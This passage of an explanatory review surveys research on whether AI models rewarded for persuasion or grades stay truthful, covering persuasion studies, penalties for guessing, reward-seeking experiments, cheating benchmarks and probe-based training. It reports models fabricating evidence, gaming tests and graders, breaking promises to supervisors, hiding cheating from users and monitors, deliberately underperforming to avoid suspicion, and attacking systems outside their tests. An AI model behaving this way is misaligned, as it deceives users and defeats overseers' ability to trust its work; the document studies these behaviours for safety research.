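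Finally, the researchers trained the prosecutors to detect fabrications while still rewarding them for shifting beliefs. The models became almost perfect at detection but used about as many misaligned strategies as before, much as larger models in the MASK benchmark were more accurate but not more honest. Penalties improved behaviour without significantly improving detection.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

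In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience in three kinds of competition. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 fictional people, who each read two messages and chose one. Training then made the models more likely to write the kind of message that the majority had preferred.

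The table shows results for the version of this training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A model that had not improved would win 50% of contests. GPT-4o identified the "falsehoods", which are misrepresentations of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won against untrained model | Messages with falsehoods, before → after |
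|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Votes, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Votes, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Engagement, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Engagement, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception is the bottom row, where Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. In the top row, Qwen's misrepresentations rose by about 40% in relative terms while its sales hardly improved, so falsehood can increase without much commercial benefit.

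The paper's abstract oversimplifies this trade-off. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The election figures come from two different models. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, do come from the same model and training method. There, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

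El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants compared 925 pairs of product descriptions and said they would be more likely to buy from the trained Llama model's description in 56.2% of cases, almost exactly the rate the simulated customers had predicted. The researchers did not run this check for votes or engagement.

### How far to trust a simulated listener

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated listeners with people who reported their beliefs after every message. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs. The others changed their minds substantially early on and then drifted partly back. An AI judge rated how human each listener's behaviour looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, ordinary language models playing listeners scored about 64, and a simulator that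 explicitly tracked a network of related beliefs scored 81.

The ordinary simulated listener was also too easily persuaded by a deliberately naive persuader, and changing the simulator changed how leading models ranked in persuasiveness. This is a problem for studies that train models against such listeners, because the models may learn to convince another language model, which is only a proxy for convincing people.

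In the Old Bailey experiment, researchers directly observed that rewarding an AI for changing beliefs can lead it to fabricate. The juror was simulated, so the experiment is only weak evidence that fabrication would sway a human jury. The juror's shift from 10% to 96% was also far larger than the changes in political opinion that researchers have measured in people, though people presumably reconsider a stranger's guilt more easily than their own politics.

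### More claims, and less accurate ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study with human listeners. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Language models with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. On a sample of claims, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

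Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's values. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The number of factual claims seemed to matter a great deal, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

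Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

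The most direct test of optimisation used best-of-N sampling. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on past conversations to predict which reply would change the listener's opinion most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The effect is modest, but the test used real listeners and scored replies only on belief change. Copying successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and made no reliable difference to persuasion.

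The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive features they had tested. The last two rows of the table follow from the two above them.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |
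| Inaccurate claims | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

Someone who talked to the most persuasive system would hear more than three times as many true claims and about seven times as many false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of trying to persuade people, not a cause of the persuasion. When they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were also not positively associated with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation is that listeners respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model that supplies 25 facts instead of 5 has to include some that are less likely to be true.

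That may also explain why fabrication looked more useful at the Old Bailey. A model arguing about housing policy can draw on thousands of real facts, but a prosecutor with a short list of evidence can only add to it by making something up. Another possible reason is that the simulated juror was more gullible than a person.

More capable models were not always more accurate in this study. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. But in one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5. The companies' own post-training seems to have mattered more than size, but they don't disclose enough about it to show why.

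### AI against debaters and canvassers

If more information makes an argument more persuasive, AI should have an advantage over even very good human speakers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

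The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, the number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

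The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of speakers, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

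If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, an AI rewarded for persuasion gets about the same reward for either. But making a true claim takes knowledge or checking, which a plausible false one doesn't require. Pressure to make more claims can therefore lower accuracy even when listeners don't prefer falsehoods.

This doesn't have to happen. Some of the AI models in the study were more accurate on average than the human speakers, while others were far less accurate. The researchers told these models to persuade but didn't train them to do it, so the study shows what listeners respond to, not what training would produce.

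A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Most of these effects were temporary. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

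### Do models persuade better when they argue for the truth?

Political issues seldom have a correct answer, so these studies can measure the accuracy of individual claims but not whether the listener ended up closer to the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Participants answered the questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed some of the questions with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which had to argue for an answer the researchers assigned.

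Four experiments gave mixed results. In the first, the planned analysis found no advantage to arguing for the truth. The model succeeded 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had been particularly unsure about those questions.

Combining all the suitable conversations from the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the model won people over 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The size of this advantage depended on how confident the listener had been:

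| Listener's initial confidence | Model argues for the truth | Model argues for a falsehood | Advantage of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

These figures come from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing the data. They cover conversations in which the listener initially disagreed, so an AI model arguing for a falsehood always faced someone who had the right answer. Most of the truth's advantage came from these listeners resisting when they were confident, rather than from the truth being much more attractive to people who had been wrong.

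GPT-4.5 could answer these questions correctly when nobody told it to mislead, so the true answer is usually the one it would have given anyway. A model that argues for a falsehood therefore has both a weaker case and an assignment that conflicts with what it would normally say. The experiments don't show how much each one handicaps the model.

Some of the transcripts suggest that the second handicap is real. Across the study, models gave up their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when it was false, but only once in 1,467 conversations when it was true. Excluding these conversations reduced the overall advantage of the truth to just below statistical significance, although the relationship with confidence remained. But giving up can also be a sign of a weak case. Nearly half of the concessions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles every day, where the false answer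 is very hard to defend consistently.

The two explanations imply different results from training models to persuade. If models argue badly for falsehoods because they are reluctant to, this training could remove both the reluctance and truth's advantage. If falsehoods are harder to defend, some of that advantage should survive. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, yet in the planned comparison it succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

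Human persuaders had often answered the questions wrongly themselves, which makes it possible to separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief. They succeeded about equally often when arguing for their own original answer (50%) and against it (48%), but they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and only 33% with false ones. In people, the truth seems to help even when the speaker didn't start out believing it. The comparison rests on only 123 conversations, and a fluent language model may be better than an ordinary person at making a bad case sound good. A comparable test of AI would need questions that the models themselves get wrong.

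### When persuasion and truth pull together

A persuader has some reason to prefer the truth when the listener is informed and confident, and can have a stronger reason when the listener later finds out the answer. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 give either right answers in four conversations or wrong answers in all four. In a fifth conversation, the model argued against something the participant correctly believed with about 95% confidence.

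| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants never learned it | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

With feedback, a record of telling the truth made the model much more persuasive. Without feedback, a model that had told four falsehoods was not significantly less persuasive than one that had told the truth. The people in the bottom row resemble most users, who ask about things they don't know and may never learn whether the answer was right. A second AI system could also give listeners this information by pointing out the first one's errors, which is the idea behind training models through debate.

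Feedback gives a persuader a reason to tell the truth only when later conversations count towards the score. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation if it had been right in the first four, and 55% if it had been right in only two of them. Suppose a lie raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points today and lowers it by 35 in one later conversation. The lie loses 15 points overall, so telling the truth scores higher if both conversations count, but lying scores higher if only today's does. For the prosecutors at the Old Bailey and the models in "Moloch's Bargain", only the current case counted, because each trial and each contest was scored separately.

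An adviser can also use a good record to mislead people. The 67% in the table are people whom a previously reliable adviser talked out of a correct answer. A system rewarded over many conversations could therefore gain by telling the truth in most of them and lying only in the most important one, or in the last. And a campaign that contacts each voter only once, just before an election, about a claim that nobody can check in time has no later conversations in which the voter's distrust could hurt it.

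## What happens when the objective is to satisfy an automatic grader?

An automatic grader can supply the feedback that human listeners usually lack. If a mathematics problem comes with an answer key, a program can quickly check every solution against it, however persuasive the working looks. Correct answers are then rewarded, and the models of Wen and colleagues became more accurate when the researchers rewarded correctness itself. But a grader checks only what its designers set it up to check. Comparing final answers can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess, and tests can't always distinguish a working program from one that merely passes them.

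### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The simplest grader awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring rewards models for guessing. Suppose a user asks what year a village bridge opened, and the model is 20% confident in its best guess. The guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the model were only 1% confident.

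Guessing can raise a test score enough to change a ranking. In an invented example, two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, but also gives the user 24 false answers. A developer who trains on this score, or uses it to choose between versions of a model, selects for guessing.

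Benchmarks commonly give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited ones that score this way, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software.

This objective rewards truth much more than maximising sales or approval does. When the model knows the answer, the true answer gets the highest score. When it doesn't know, it has a reason to guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than admitting ignorance and a guess has some chance of being right. A model that states a guess as fact when it sees only a 20% chance of being right is also being dishonest, since it believes the statement is probably false.

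### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let p be the model's confidence in its best answer and λ the penalty for getting it wrong. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × λ

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants guessing to pay only above some confidence t should therefore set

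λ = t / (1 − t)

| Answering pays above a confidence of | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a 20% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this formula gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of about 67%.) With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the hundred-question test scores 76 − 24 = 52, less than the 70 scored by the model that admits when it doesn't know.

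Partial credit for "I don't know" can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and "I don't know" scores 0. Adding λ to every score and dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which option is best. A correct answer then scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" t = λ/(1 + λ). Awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know" therefore creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for a mistake. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for abstaining in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

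Choosing the threshold is harder than calculating the penalty. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the users. They suggest stating a confidence threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, in each question's instructions so that everyone knows the rules. They also want the established benchmarks to adopt such thresholds, because adding a separate test for made-up answers would leave the incentive to guess in place on all the other benchmarks.

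Training with a fixed penalty has a similar drawback, because it teaches the model a single confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that TruthRL, an earlier method, used a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper proposes training one model that can adjust to different confidence targets.

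No penalty can stop a model from stating a falsehood it is sure of. A model that is 95% confident in a myth will state it even at the strictest threshold in the table. Penalties also work only if the grader can recognize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that some benchmarks use language models as graders, and that these graders occasionally accept a wrong bluff as correct.

### When a high grade no longer requires the work

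Models increasingly work as *agents*, which use tools and carry out long tasks on a computer. An agent might spend an hour repairing a program, and then the grader runs tests and awards a point if they all pass. The agent can earn that point by repairing the program, but perhaps also by editing the tests or finding someone else's solution.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all such behaviour. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes systems that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. METR found that when asked about these strategies, the same systems disavowed them and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them.

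Reward hacking can come from different learned objectives. A model may have picked up a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, or it may have learned to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A developer can remove a narrow habit by fixing the tests, but a reward-seeking model will look for whatever scores well on the new ones.

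### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model can be hard to spot because it behaves well whenever its grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get round this by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proceed in four steps:

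1. They describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other world, the two preferences are swapped.
2. A language model writes thousands of documents set in each world, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the tested model on each set of documents, which leaves the two copies with opposite beliefs.
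4. Both copies do the same tasks. The more their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how an AI system responds, so the model has no example to copy. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead works less well, because a capable model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised the choice between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

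The documents describe a second authority because, in early trials where they described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, using harmless matters of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which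 the researchers attribute mainly to weak training of that version.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

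### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty, because quotation marks have little to do with truth. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool. It then finds that it can complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
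|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint did not behave like a model firmly committed to its promises, which would have kept them in both rows, or like one that followed its developer's wishes, which would have broken more of them in the second row than in the first.

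The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to this 87% rate before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded completion changed little, perhaps because its training had already taught it this. Almost all the effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

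In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. The difference between beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

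These results are unusually direct evidence about a learned objective. A developer who had seen only the 9% would have thought the late checkpoint fairly honest, but its honesty depended on being rewarded, as did the mattress assistant's true refund offer. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model values a high grade for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that may be strong in coding and weak in ordinary conversation.

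The percentages come from checkpoints of one training run of one family of models, and are not estimates for o3 as OpenAI released it or for any current product. The tasks were short, and fine-tuning on fictional documents may have had side effects. Safety training might remove the dependence on the grader, or it might just teach the model that graders reward honesty. These two outcomes would be hard to distinguish with ordinary tests.

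Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found similar signs when it monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, the model appeared to be representing a grader, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

### How often current models cheat

The available evidence on finished models mostly concerns what they do rather than why. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Each test has rules about which systems the model may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task.

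The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, with GPT-5.4 cheating most often. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the test or probed the testing software for answers. The institute, AISI, regards its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

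One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model taking it tried to reach AISI's own systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company, Hugging Face. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that gaming the reward was a contributing factor.

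Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, designed their benchmark to tempt models to cheat. Each task makes it clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a planted clue to a way of cheating. For example, an agent might have to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, while the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

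The overall rate is the average over ten categories of task. These are the results for five of the nine agents:

| Agent | Mathematical research | Menial computation | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 43% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

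In the mathematics tasks, cheating usually meant opening an archive said to contain a proof that the agent was supposed to find itself. Even Claude Opus 5.5, by far the most honest agent overall, cheated like this in most of its attempts.

The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's rates of reward hacking over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

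### Why the rates differ so widely

Some of the variation is between models. Three of them appear in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker, and Claude Opus 5.5 does far better than the other two on both:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

All three have lower cheating rates on Gray Swan's test, so the rate also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra cheated at a rate of 47% on CheatBench, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may well have reduced cheating between the two versions, but some of the drop probably comes from changing the test.

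The choice of tasks strongly affects the measured rate of cheating. GPT-6 Astra cheated in all its menial-computation tasks and in none of its software-engineering tasks, so a benchmark could report almost any rate for it depending on its mix of the two. AISI's figures come from tests of hacking ability in which models had to find their own shortcuts, whereas CheatBench plants shortcuts in its tasks. CheatBench stresses that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the planted ones.

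The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. AISI states the rules in its tests, but most CheatBench tasks leave the expectation of honest work to common sense, as a job interviewer would. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work, cheating often fell substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence, replacing a request to beat the best chess programs with one to show ability against other players. The original request may have made outside help seem acceptable.

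Reported cheating rates also depend on what researchers count. In an earlier audit of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) had relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) also counts failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure, which an audit limited to successful runs would miss. Repeated attempts can also raise the rate, because CheatBench counts a software-engineering task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent that cheated independently in 10% of attempts would cheat at least once in 41% of tasks if it had five attempts at each.

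Average rates can also differ in what they count. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario, so Gray Swan's figure must combine repeated runs or partial scores. CheatBench's overall rate includes a sycophancy category, which measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's view, not how often it cheats. These benchmarks are therefore better for comparing models on the same tasks than for estimating how often a user's own agent will cheat.

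Studies disagree about whether cheating grows with capability. AISI found no clear trend across developers and concluded that the details of training matter more. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer ones, even when they found an opportunity. Both could be right, because newer models differ in training as well as ability, and neither comparison separates the two.

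### Do models admit to cheating?

An agent that cheats can mislead the user about its work without stating a falsehood. If a coding agent has rewritten the tests, "all the tests now pass" is literally true. Other cases are plainly deceptive. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* mentions agents that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, which a client could mistake for the work they had ordered. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the right answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

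Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge an action, they often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, in which case they would be honest but false.

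Reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while working, helps detect cheating only some of the time. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes as it works, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. When a model's reasoning did address whether an action would be cheating, the model sometimes took the action anyway.

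A CheatBench transcript shows that such reasoning guarantees little. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checking program rejected its designs seven times, the model found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened the file with its next command. Phan and colleagues also found that agents cheated no less in runs where they said they suspected someone was testing their honesty.

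### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Experiments suggest that cheating on tests can spread to other behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the company had used to train its real models. The model learned to exploit those tasks.

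The researchers tracked misconduct with six other evaluations and averaged the results. They counted hacking as having begun once more than 2% of attempts in a training step were successful hacks. Misconduct rose on all six evaluations at about that time. It included cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code, neither of which the coding tasks had rewarded. For comparison, they trained a model on the same tasks while discouraging hacking.

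The experiment shows that a flaw in a coding test can affect behaviour unrelated to code. It doesn't show how often hacking would arise and spread in ordinary training, because the documents gave the model a head start. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* separately reports that models fine-tuned on mild examples of reward hacking became more likely to hack when doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. The post describes this as only some evidence of a broader effect, since the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

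One explanation is that a model learns something more general than the particular trick. Højmark and colleagues tested this with two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both had learned to pass by changing the test files. The researchers gave each model opposite beliefs about whether its grader preferred a certain way of writing lists, and compared its behaviour under each belief. In gpt-oss-120b, the average difference was 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training and 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

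The documents in this experiment never mentioned changing test files. Both models apparently became more inclined to satisfy graders in general, though the effect on Kimi K2.5 was small. Redwood's staff had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply than the other model.

### Training models not to cheat

A developer can try to keep cheating on tests from leading to wider misconduct without stopping the cheating itself. In *inoculation prompting*, the training instructions tell the model that exploiting the test is acceptable. Cheating is then less likely to teach the model to do things its developers don't want, because they have allowed it in this setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this prevented much of the wider misconduct. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which undesirable behaviour still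 emerged.

Another approach is to reward the way a model reaches its answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a probe to estimate how strongly the model's internal activity represents cheating. The researchers, at the AI company Goodfire, then subtract this estimate from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × cheating score

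In this formula, λ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that solves a problem honestly keeps its full reward, while one that looks up the answer loses part of its reward even though its answer is just as correct.

*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, TIME, 5 November 2026) describes the results. The researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, which they told the models not to open. After ordinary training, the models opened it almost every time, but with the penalty they almost never did. When the researchers then gave both kinds of model chess problems, those that had learned to cheat at mathematics looked at the answers 99% of the time, and those trained with the penalty less than 1%. Honest habits can apparently spread from one task to another too, at least between two tasks with the same temptation.

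The danger is that the probe becomes one more grader. A model can lower its cheating score by cheating less, or by changing its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects cheating. The training update has a separate part for each route. One part makes actions with a high cheating score rarer. The other, which developers can switch off, adjusts the model's internal activity to lower the score of those same actions.

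Fel and colleagues found that leaving the second part on made the original probe much less reliable, even though the cheating had stopped. With it off, the probe stayed largely reliable. When the original probe failed, they could usually recover the signal by fitting a new one to the trained model. Sometimes the information had moved into a more complicated pattern that only a more elaborate probe could detect.

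They also reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the preference data that had encouraged it. They did this with a different penalty, which discourages a model from choosing between replies based on whether they agree with the user. The model can still represent the user's opinion, which it needs to do to disagree politely.

These results are promising, but according to Booth, the tested models were roughly one three-hundredth the size of the leading systems, and nobody yet knows whether the method works on the complex tasks used to train those systems. The puzzles also offered a single, obvious way to cheat, which makes it easier to train a probe to detect cheating. A probe trained on known kinds of cheating might not detect a new one.

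Developers can also give a separate reward for reporting honestly on the work, but that reward needs a grader too, and agents can game it. Phan and colleagues note that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to game an honesty reward with excessive disclaimers.

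## Can truth itself be made the objective?

To reward an AI for truth, a developer needs some way to decide what is true. This could be an answer key, a panel of experts or another model, but training will then reward any answer it marks as true, including false ones. Evans and colleagues point out that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, so any mechanism people could specify would make errors. They compare people judging the claims of a very advanced AI to a hunter-gatherer asked whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

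The penalty for fabrication at the Old Bailey and the scoring rules that encourage a system to admit ignorance both relied on a grader that had the facts. It is less clear what to reward when the system has more knowledge than its grader.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. Another part searches through many sequences. People, or a model that imitates their ratings, rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage is rated highest.

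Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a perfect fake gets the same rating as one that stops the thief, because the footage looks the same. More cameras would help for a while, but the owner would have to keep adding them, because the system searches for plans whose footage looks good.

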